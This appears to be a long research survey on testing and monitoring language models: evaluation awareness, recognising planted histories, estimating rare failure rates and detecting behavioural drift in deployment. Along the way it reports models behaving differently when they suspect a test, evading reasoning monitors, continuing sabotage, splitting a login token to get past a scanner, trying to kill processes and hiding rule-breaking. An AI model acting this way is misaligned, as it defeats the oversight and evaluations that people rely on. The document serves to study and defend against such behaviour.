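Kirk and colleagues' later sabotage study drew on real research code for its simulated tool results. When asked afterwards, all four models classified every sabotage transcript as a test. The preview version of Opus 4.7 raised the possibility that it was being tested, unprompted, in 21.7% of runs.

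*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on the same 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

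The wording of the question had a large effect. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can consist of genuine work. An evaluator who asks only one question could therefore badly underestimate a model's ability to recognize test transcripts.

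### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Models say they suspect a test much less often unprompted than when asked. Across AISI's first set of scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning. A model that mentions a test doesn't necessarily believe it is in one, since models often raised the possibility, went on with the task, and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

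The test procedure can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. Petri's auditor may roll a conversation back when the target voices suspicion, so the final branch contains fewer such remarks. AISI points out that the auditor may just be finding a branch in which the model is suspicious but doesn't say so.

Developers can look for unspoken awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarizes Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview. In 6.5% of turns, internal activity indicated awareness that the model didn't express. The model expressed awareness in another 1.1% of turns, so reading the output alone would have found about one in seven of the turns with a clear sign of awareness. Internal activity clearly matched the expressed awareness in only 0.3% of turns, so the internal measure missed most of the spoken cases.

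The 2026 system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, describe a rise in evaluation awareness, meaning that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had significant rates of this awareness and did not always express it. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found significantly more spoken awareness than in earlier models, along with internal activity that could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use, but it had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. In November, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If these trends continue, counting the remarks in which a model says it suspects a test will become less useful while awareness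 becomes more common.

### Recognising another author's words

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied prefill awareness using harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. If the planted text were a speech about taking over the world, a model might reject it simply because it objects to the content, whether or not it recognizes the speech as planted. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then inserted an argument for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a made-up earlier turn.

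When asked whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere, Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were. It never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the most effective prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Whether a model detected the inserted text had little to do with whether it returned to its usual preference, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models and conditions. When the inserted text was a made-up earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion in 28% of cases, and identified it but went along with it in 4%. When the inserted text was the start of its answer, it identified the text but went along with it in 28% of cases. An evaluator who relied on the model's answer to "did you write this?" would sometimes have overestimated the insertion's effect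 on its behaviour and sometimes underestimated it.

The style of the inserted reasoning mainly affected whether models detected it, and the preference itself mainly affected whether they resisted it. When another model reworded the reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it far more often but were hardly any more likely to resist it. They may return to a stable preference without working out who wrote the text.

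G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found an effect of authorship that doesn't depend on asking the model anything. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions,

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Low entropy means that the model is confident about what comes next. In comparisons among five open models, each had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's, and the researchers put the overall difference at three to four times. The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models they tested and grew with size. If a foreign history makes a model less certain, it could change how often a rare action occurs, even when the model notices nothing.

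They also found that a different mechanism produces the model's explicit answer. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to choose a topic as soon as it read a request such as "Think of a food". If the researchers started its answer with haggis, it could report the interference. But it stopped reporting it when they replaced its stored representation of the request with one from a request to describe haggis. The entropy-related part of this change had no effect on whether the model reported interference. These experiments used older models and simple prompts, so it is unknown how large the effect would be in a long agent run, where the model's own words alternate with tool results.

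The evidence from realistic histories is mixed. Kirk and colleagues found little prefill awareness in their sabotage continuations. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of misaligned histories when asked. The two studies used different models and transcripts, and the 88% has no control group because the researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly by itself. A model that disowns a history may mean that it wouldn't behave that way. In coding runs, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successes as their own work than failures, and Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes.

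When the researchers replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and held everything else fixed, several models could still detect the replacement. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue, just Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned the replacement, and they did so rarely.

### The direction of the bias

The usual worry is that models behave better when they notice a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in 2025 Anthropic found Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after it recognised one. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, although the model remained at least as aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic did not suspect the model of wanting to deceive, and suggested that noticing a test might just bring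 its ethical principles to mind, but the test results would be biased in the same way under either explanation.

The difference in behavior can be large if the model is good at detecting tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it considers real and in none that it considers tests. If its beliefs matched the answers GPT-5.2's detector gave, it would misbehave in about 0.95% of real conversations but at most 0.011% of test ones. Those answers came from direct questions, so they probably overstate how often a model, while working, thinks it is being tested.

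A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks that nothing real is at stake. Mythos 5 often gave this excuse in AISI's replays. This makes the measured rate of bad behaviour too high, at least compared with use in which the model recognises real people as real. But Mythos 5 made the same excuse about a real maintainer, so its behaviour when it thinks it is in a simulation can also indicate a risk in real use.

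Sometimes the direction of the difference is unknown. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on extreme scenarios such as blackmail because the model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). Frequent remarks about testing establish that a is high, but they do not show the sign of m_T − m_R. In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI distinguishes reasoning about grading from acting on it, and cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

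Histories the model didn't write have the same problem. A model may refuse to continue planted sabotage because it doesn't treat the sabotage as its own, even though it would have continued sabotage it had started itself. In that case, the continuation rates AISI measured are too low. But a model might also continue the sabotage because it treats the transcript as a role to play, or because the unfamiliar text makes its next step less predictable. In that case, the rates are too high. No experiment has yet compared how often a model continues its own sabotage with how often it continues someone else's.

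### What more realistic histories can fix

Using the model's own past outputs is the most direct way to avoid a history written by another author. Regenerating only the end of a conversation isn't enough. Li and colleagues had six models rate how test-like real conversations written by each of the six seemed, and every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the least test-like. The author's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. When the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages, the original author's identity still explained 8% to 11%, with no steady decline. Models rated their own family's conversations only slightly differently from others, so this is a lasting effect of the author's style rather than evidence that models recognise themselves.

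Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same model family, but a new model has few of these before release. Even genuine outputs can look foreign after software has stored and reloaded them. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the testing software inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign of who wrote the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed its answers.

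Imitating the target model's style is a weaker substitute. Giving the writer of the insertions examples of the target model's responses made explicit detection less common. But style has little effect on resistance, so an evaluator could make a history pass the authorship question without making the model's response to it any more natural.

Using real code and tools removes clues in the environment, but it can't make an improbable task ordinary. AISI argues that this may matter less than it seems, because if a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, then a and b are both high and the bias is small. This argument holds only if such tasks occur in deployment and look the same there. If a company never asks a model to help replace itself, it has no real cases to check this against.

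Matched controls help identify what reveals a test to the model. AISI ran ordinary tasks in the test scaffold and found that the scaffold was not what revealed the sabotage scenarios as tests. A control for prefill awareness would mix the model's own turns with turns of similar quality that it didn't write, so that a model that disowns every turn doesn't appear able to recognize its own. But AISI's real runs all came from Sonnet 4.5 and AISI staff, so its near-chance result may not extend to other companies' work.

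These controls also depend on models answering honestly when asked whether a transcript is a test, and Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether they do. An evaluator can avoid relying on the model's answers by giving it the same routine work in the scaffold and in real use, then comparing how often it cuts corners. This only works for faults common enough to appear in both samples, and most serious faults are too rare.

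## How much can testing show about histories that were never tested?

Evaluators can test only a sample of the histories a model will meet, and a rare fault will usually be missing from it. A clean result still limits how common the fault can be. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

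p = 3 / n

If n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 0.3% after 1,000 such tests and 0.003% after 100,000.

In their work on simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies in ChatGPT. By the rule of three, 100,000 clean replies would support this for one kind of misbehaviour, if the audit recognised it the first time it occurred. They used about 700,000 because they assumed the audit was certain to notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. A behaviour at the threshold rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The chance that at least one of ten such kinds would occur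 fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The conclusion still depends on the audit noticing every kind that occurs at least ten times. If an audit recognises only half of all failures, the limit that a clean result supports is twice as high.

A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has only a 7% chance of appearing at least once in 700,000 replies. Showing that its rate is no higher than one in ten million would take 30 million replies without a failure. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). At that volume, the failure would happen about 250 times a day.

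Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test with no failures should change our beliefs about a model. Suppose the model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A run of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark of harmful requests, is about 14 times as likely to produce no failures at the lower rate, so that result is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one.

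Kaur applies the same reasoning to searches for bad behaviour. If a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, an unsuccessful search is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it succeeds against nearly all models of both kinds, an unsuccessful search gives the evaluator little evidence about which kind the model is. To find these percentages, evaluators would need to run the search on models they know have the fault, for example because they trained it in.

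### Small risks over many steps

An agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step will fail at least once in 18% of runs of 2,000 steps. If the chance doubles halfway through the run, this rises to 26%. In either case, an evaluator who ran 1,000 one-step tests from fresh sessions would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. No number of such tests could reveal the doubling.

After those 1,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per step. At that rate, an agent would fail in more than 99% of 2,000-step runs, so the tests don't rule out almost certain failure in long use.

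To show that fewer than 1% of these runs fail, the evaluator would need to show that the failure rate per step is below about 1 in 200,000, which takes 600,000 clean one-step tests. Running 300 clean tests of the full 2,000 steps would also work. These contain the same number of steps, but the evaluator no longer has to assume that step 1,900 is as safe as step 1, because the evaluator counts how many whole runs contain a failure. Full runs take more compute, since the model has to process a longer history at each step, but they are the better choice when the question is about long use.

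Measuring a doubling in the failure rate is harder than setting an upper limit on the total number of failures. If failures are independent and runs continue after a failure, distinguishing a doubled rate from a constant one takes about 70 failures by the usual statistical standards. With 0.3 failures expected per run, that requires roughly 230 full runs.

### Why a thousand turns are not a thousand tests

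Counting every turn of a long run as a separate test might save money, but it would overstate the evidence, because turns from the same run share a user, a task and most of their history. Whether an agent reads its instructions correctly at step 10 may determine whether steps 11 to 200 all go well or all go wrong, so 190 clean results may be largely one result repeated.

Survey statisticians correct for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also discusses. For runs of n steps, the design effect is

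1 + ρ(n − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two steps in the same run. Dividing the total number of steps by the design effect gives the number of independent tests they are worth. With 50 runs of 200 steps and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 10,000 steps are worth about 480 tests. If none of them fails, the limit on the failure rate is roughly 0.6%, where a naive count would have given 0.03%.

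Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when several questions are about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard errors on two popular benchmarks. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if they triple, the naive calculation overstated the effective sample size by a factor of nine.

The correction matters most when every step passes, but the results then contain no variation from which to estimate ρ. The safe course in that case is to count runs instead of steps, so 50 runs without a failure show only that fewer than about 6% of runs fail. Similarly, continuing one saved history a thousand times gives an accurate failure rate for that history but almost no information about others.

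### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Several methods can estimate a rare failure rate from far fewer tests than direct sampling needs, but each requires some knowledge of where failures are likely.

Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling. The evaluator divides histories into groups, tests more of the dangerous ones, and then corrects for having done so:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of real use × failure rate in the group)

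Suppose agents come across somebody else's password in 0.1% of real histories, and misuse it in one in a thousand of those. The overall rate is one in a million. A uniform sample of 100,000 histories would include about 100 with a password and probably no misuse. If the evaluator instead draws half the sample from histories with a password, the sample should contain about 50 cases of misuse, enough for a good estimate.

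The correction requires an accurate figure for how common each group is. Stratified sampling can also measure the suspected danger precisely and still miss another in the histories outside the password group. Even if all 50,000 tests of those histories are clean, the rule of three allows a failure rate of 60 in a million among them, which is 60 times the risk the evaluator set out to measure.

Splitting a rare path into stages can further reduce the computation needed. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in one run in 100, finds a forbidden way round it in one in 100 of those cases, and takes it in one in 100 of those. The whole path then has a probability of one in a million, so an evaluator would need about ten million ordinary runs to see it ten times. With splitting, the evaluator starts 1,000 runs, saves the ten or so that meet an obstacle, and runs 1,000 continuations from them in total.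 The evaluator then saves the continuations that find the forbidden way and runs another 1,000 from those. This takes 3,000 partial runs, and the resulting estimate would typically be off by about 55% through chance alone.

The three probabilities have to be conditional, so each later stage must be tested on histories that actually passed through the stage before it. Testing each stage in a fresh session and multiplying the results assumes that the earlier stages don't affect the later ones. If meeting the obstacle makes the agent ten times as likely to find the forbidden route, and finding it makes the agent ten times as likely to use it, the true probability is 1 in 10,000, while multiplying the fresh-session results would give 1 in 1,000,000. The method also misses failures that skip a stage, and its estimates for later stages depend heavily on the few histories that get through the earlier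 ones.

Liu and colleagues apply splitting within a single response. At intervals, their method sorts partly written responses into groups, copies those in sparsely filled groups and discards some from crowded ones. It adjusts each response's statistical weight so that this doesn't bias the estimate. They tried it on a very small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version, which grouped responses by the model's internal activity early on and by a toxicity score later, needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. When the groups were random, the method found no toxic story in 91% of trials. The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but a single trial is of little use without a signal that shows which partial responses are likely to become toxic.

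For long histories, evaluators would need a similar signal of progress towards a failure that may be hundreds of steps away. Such a method can give an estimate of zero just because its search failed. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid many of these false zeros by splitting in the space of a model's internal activity instead of its text. But their method must assume a distribution for that activity, and the estimate is biased if the assumption is wrong. They tested it on models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model.

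Importance sampling makes the failure common on purpose. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample responses x from it, and estimate the original model's failure rate as

average of [P(x | original) / P(x | unsafe)] × harm(x)

where harm(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often as the original counts for a hundredth. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for a rate near 1 in 10,000.

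The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can, or the estimate will leave some out. This matters when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues built estimators for one level of toxicity, then reused the samples to estimate the rate at a lower level. Two methods that sample from a distorted model, including the one from Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low, while most versions of splitting were off by at most 3%.

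Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations by multiplying the probability ratios from all the turns, but they tested only single replies. The product could become very unstable. For example, if the ratio at each turn is 2 a third of the time and ½ otherwise, it averages 1, but after 20 turns a few samples would carry nearly all the weight. About 3,300 samples would then give as much information as one ordinary sample.

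*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also makes failures more common, by reversing the change that safety training made to a model's output probabilities. It measures the modified model's failure rate and uses it to estimate the original model's rate. This requires the rate to change in a regular way as the amplification increases, so it has to be measured before it levels off.

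### Extrapolating from the most dangerous cases

An evaluation may use a thousand queries while a deployment handles millions, so the worst query in deployment will probably be worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how much worse. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to it shows the bad behaviour, which is above zero even for queries the model nearly always refuses. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to the number expected in deployment.

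A straight line on this scale means each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Log p (base 10) has halved from −8 to −4. Halving it again gives a forecast of 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and halving it once more gives 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000. An evaluator who sampled one response to each of the first thousand queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

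When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling responses and judging them. The method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

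Small risks add up over queries as they do over steps. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Later work has made it possible to estimate the individual probabilities with less computation and has shown how sensitive they are to wording. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the rest, with good results. That was a fairly easy test, because the random split seems to have put different wordings of the same requests in both groups.

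The same approach could work for long histories, with sampled histories in place of queries. It would require many continuations of each history, and the published tests cover only single queries and standing instructions, not long runs. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the worst cases stay on the same trend line. They checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would take more than six.

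### A trigger that no sample contains

Suppose an agent starts hiding its mistakes only after the third compaction of a run, and no history in the sample has more than two. Direct sampling will find nothing, however many tests the evaluator runs. Stratified sampling will miss the failure too if nobody has defined a group for runs with three or more compactions. Splitting fails because nothing in the first two compactions shows that a run is getting closer to the failure. Importance sampling makes harmful responses more common, but only in histories the evaluator already has. Extrapolation fails because the line is based on the worst of the histories without the trigger, and the failure rate jumps when the trigger appears.

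If a share u of real histories lies outside the kinds that the evaluator sampled, then

overall failure rate ≤ failure rate inside the sampled kinds + u

because at worst the model fails in every history outside. To establish a limit of one in ten million, the evaluator would therefore have to show that fewer than one in ten million real histories are of an untested kind, or have some other reason to think the model behaves well in them.

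Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate u, the share of further histories that will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is roughly the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. If an evaluator sorts 100,000 histories into kinds and 200 kinds appear only once, u is about 0.2%, which is 20,000 times a limit of one in ten million. The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the histories, and it holds only while people use the model in the same way. A new tool, a longer context window or a determined attacker can suddenly raise u.

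### Making fewer histories possible

A developer can also reduce u by preventing untested histories. If the software ends every run at the second compaction, a fault that appears only after a third cannot cause harm.

In February 2023, after the first week of publicly testing Bing's chat mode, Microsoft found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into unhelpful answers in the wrong tone, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reports. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, with the context cleared after each session. A follow-up a few days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, acknowledged that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions.

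The limit greatly reduced the number of possible histories to test. If a user has ten sensible messages to choose from at each turn, there are 100,000 possible sequences over five turns, few enough to test them all, but a million billion over 15. The model's replies add further variety, and a user can paste a long document into a single turn, so a developer who wants this reduction also has to limit the length and sources of the text.

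Microsoft's data suggested that limiting chats would lose little, since most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But counting conversations understates the loss, because if the other 99% averaged six messages, the long ones would contain at least about 8% of all messages. Users asked for longer chats almost immediately, and Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day within the week. By the end of March, the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

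Such a limit would be far more restrictive today, because an agent can't rewrite a large program or read 330,000 tokens of research in five short turns. The work would have to be split into sessions, with a reset between them and some record carried from one to the next.

Resets reduce the risk from drift but not the risk that accumulates over many steps. An agent with a constant failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per step will fail in 18% of 2,000-step jobs, whether it works in one session or twenty. If its failure rate would double after step 1,000, a reset at that point keeps the risk of failure at 18% instead of 26%. But if the agent then needs another 1,000 steps to reread files and repeat lost work, the risk is back to 26%.

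What an agent carries over after a reset also matters. A free-text note can contain almost anything, including a plan to break the rules. A record with 20 yes-or-no fields has only about a million possible states, so a developer can automatically check each one for forbidden combinations. But with such a strict format, the agent loses any information that doesn't fit the fields, such as why an earlier approach failed or an unusual restriction the user mentioned.

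Removing history can also make a model less safe, which is why OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier danger signs. A developer who clears the context after every session therefore has to keep some warnings from earlier sessions and test how the model behaves with and without them.

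## How can drift be noticed while the model is in use?

Users of any popular model will produce histories that its evaluators neither sampled nor ruled out, so developers also have to look for drift after release. They can repeat the release tests on live traffic, read each run as it happens, put test questions to a copy of a session, or measure the network's internal activity.

### Repeating the release tests on live traffic

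After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues ran their graders on its real traffic to check their forecasts. A developer can repeat this every week and plot the rates on a control chart, which factories use to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation.

Suppose a developer samples 100,000 replies a week and expects to find 40 invented tool results. If nothing changes, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3. Control limits set three standard deviations either side of the expected count run from 21 to 59, and the count will fall outside them by chance in about 0.3% of weeks. A developer who tracks 20 behaviours this way will get roughly three false alarms a year.

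These limits are probably too narrow, given how much Williams and colleagues saw rates vary from week to week. The developer should set them from the spread in weekly rates over several months of ordinary weeks.

Because the weights are frozen, a count outside the limits probably means that the mix of histories has changed, which isn't yet evidence of drift. Sessions may have become longer or memory files fuller, which can cause drift. But a news story may also have brought in new users, or the developer may have rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every session. Suppose the rate is 20 per 100,000 replies in short conversations and 100 in long ones. If long conversations grow from 10% to 20% of replies, the overall rate rises from 28 to 36, even though neither group's rate has changed.

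If the developer charts each kind of request, session length and system prompt separately, a change in the mix of traffic won't look like a change in the model's behaviour. To measure the effect of a new system prompt, the developer can replay a fixed set of saved histories with the old and new versions. Replaying the same set every week without deliberately changing anything should give steady results. If it doesn't, the serving software, the grader or the weights have changed.

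To look for drift within sessions, the developer can plot the rate against the turn number instead of the date. The plot should compare similar requests from early and late in the same long sessions, because people who stay for fifty turns differ from those who leave after five.

### Reading the whole run

Tracking weekly rates can't stop a single run that is going wrong. Many controls on agents check one action at a time, blocking a forbidden command or asking the user to approve a sensitive one. OpenAI's long-running research model got around one such control by splitting a login token into two disguised pieces and joining them only when the program ran, so the scanner never had a whole token to detect.

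After pausing access to that model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the run and decides whether it should continue. OpenAI designed the first version to be cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

In OpenAI's replay test, the safeguards missed only actions that the company judged low-severity. In one case, the model's shell had frozen, and the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. Luck like this can make a miss look minor, so developers should grade what the model attempted as well as what it damaged. OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor pauses a session or how many of those pauses are mistaken.

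Letting users decide whether an alarm matters also has a drawback. They know the task best, but they want it finished, and someone who has watched an agent work well for ten hours may be quick to let it continue.

Simpler monitors can run alongside a language model. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) computes 31 counts, rates and indicators from an agent's log, including measures of repeated actions, loops and errors. Some of these problems appear only over many steps, so checking each step separately would miss them.

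### Carrying warnings from one chat to the next

A monitor that starts afresh with each chat will miss danger signs that are spread over several chats. OpenAI's safety summaries of May 2026 are meant to address this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which aren't used for general memory or personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation it should cover, and how long the model should consider it.

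OpenAI reports gains across chats of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others, but it gives no starting rates, so we can't tell how much risk remains. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note about someone's intentions could affect later conversations without that person knowing why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

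### Asking a copy of the session

A monitor that reads only the transcript has a limit that no amount of skill can remove. Drift is the difference between how a model answers with a history and without it, and the transcript contains only one of the two answers. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out the consequences for faults of this kind. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad transcripts that a monitor flags and the share of clean ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. For a monitor that sees one transcript at a time,

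balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the transcripts that bad and clean runs produce. If that distance is 0.2, even an ideal monitor can't exceed 60%.

Xu tested how well language models, acting as monitors, could detect leaks of one customer's data to another. The cases were built so that no single transcript revealed the leak. The models scored 50.5% on average, and 50.4% when told to imagine a second run and compare. When they were given an actual second run, in which the other customer's data had changed, they scored 65.8%. Adding an explicit rule for comparing the two runs raised the score to 90.0%.

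To get a second answer during deployment, a developer can copy the live session, ask the copy a test question, record the answer and delete the copy. The original session continues undisturbed. Asking the question there would add it to the history and might change what the agent did next.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used this method on recordings. Twenty-nine people donated 57 long sessions, mostly of software work, with up to 2,484 user turns each. The researchers cut the recordings at regular points and around each compaction, then asked a model questions such as which programming language it liked best. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer matched the model's usual assistant manner. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is

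average score after filler − average score after the real session

In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3 on the questions about coding. The drift usually appeared early and did not build up steadily. Compaction didn't remove it. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter.

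The size of the effect is uncertain. The main judge's scores gave a mean gap of 0.165 across all 57 sessions, but five judges differed on whether the average gap was positive or negative, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. They agreed more on which models drifted more. A developer who uses such probes should therefore keep the same judge and track changes in its scores, rather than rely heavily on the absolute scores.

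Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the models' manner about as much as the real ones did, so the cause seems to be agentic work in general rather than the course of a particular session. All 23 models in the main comparison received a history that Claude had written, so the result is weak evidence of how each would drift in its own work. A live copy would avoid that problem because it contains the model's own history.

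Naming a favourite programming language is also harmless, so a safety probe would need questions whose answers matter, such as whether the agent still intends to follow a restriction from the start of the run.

No published work seems to describe routine drift probes of live deployments, but some related systems use similar methods. *Second Thought* (2026) copies a running agent's history into several branches that reason while the agent acts and waits for results. One branch recalls restrictions from early in the run that may no longer influence the agent, though the branches are meant to help the agent rather than measure it. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* also queries an agent repeatedly in its current context and checks whether its stated intentions match its proposed actions.

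The developer needs a baseline to measure drift with such queries. *SPASM* (2026), a system that simulates conversations between characters, records answers to a few questions before each conversation begins. It repeats the questions later, converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measures how much the new vector differs in direction from the original.

Copying a conversation is easy because it consists of text, but an agent also has open files, running programs and partly finished tool calls. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) explains that most agent frameworks can't branch a run because they can't reconstruct its state. The frameworks that can branch a run usually have to repeat and pay again for the earlier model calls. The paper's design logs every event and reuses the stored responses up to the point where the copy begins. For agents that work inside interactive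 tools, *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes copying the running tools directly instead of saving everything to files and restarting.

Asking a copy of the model a question that needs no tools takes fewer resources, but the answer may be misleading. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI asked models about rule-breaking they had just committed in its cybersecurity tests, they identified it and called it wrong less than half the time. In AISI's replays of its July incident, Mythos 5 agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. Letting the copy continue its work for a few steps, with an opportunity to break a rule, would give better evidence. All its tools must then be simulated, or the probe could cause real harm. The model may also recognise an abrupt change of subject as a test.

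### Measuring the network's internal activity

Developers can also measure a network's internal activity while it writes ordinary replies, without asking it extra questions. In 2025, Anthropic's work on persona vectors identified directions in this activity that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user or make things up. According to *The Assistant Axis*, persona vectors can detect character changes caused by further training. A frozen model gets no further training, so similar measurements would help here only if they can also detect changes over a conversation.

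Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere derived the assistant axis by having three open models play 275 characters and recording each model's average internal activity for each character. The axis is the activity of the usual assistant minus the average over all the characters. A monitor can project the model's activity during each new reply onto this axis to get a single number. A low number means the model is far from the usual assistant.

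The therapy-like and philosophical conversations that lowered this number most also carry more risk, because low values are associated with harmful answers. In Qwen 3 32B, for example, the model's position on the axis in one turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the next. But the axis measures distance from the assistant, not harmfulness. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

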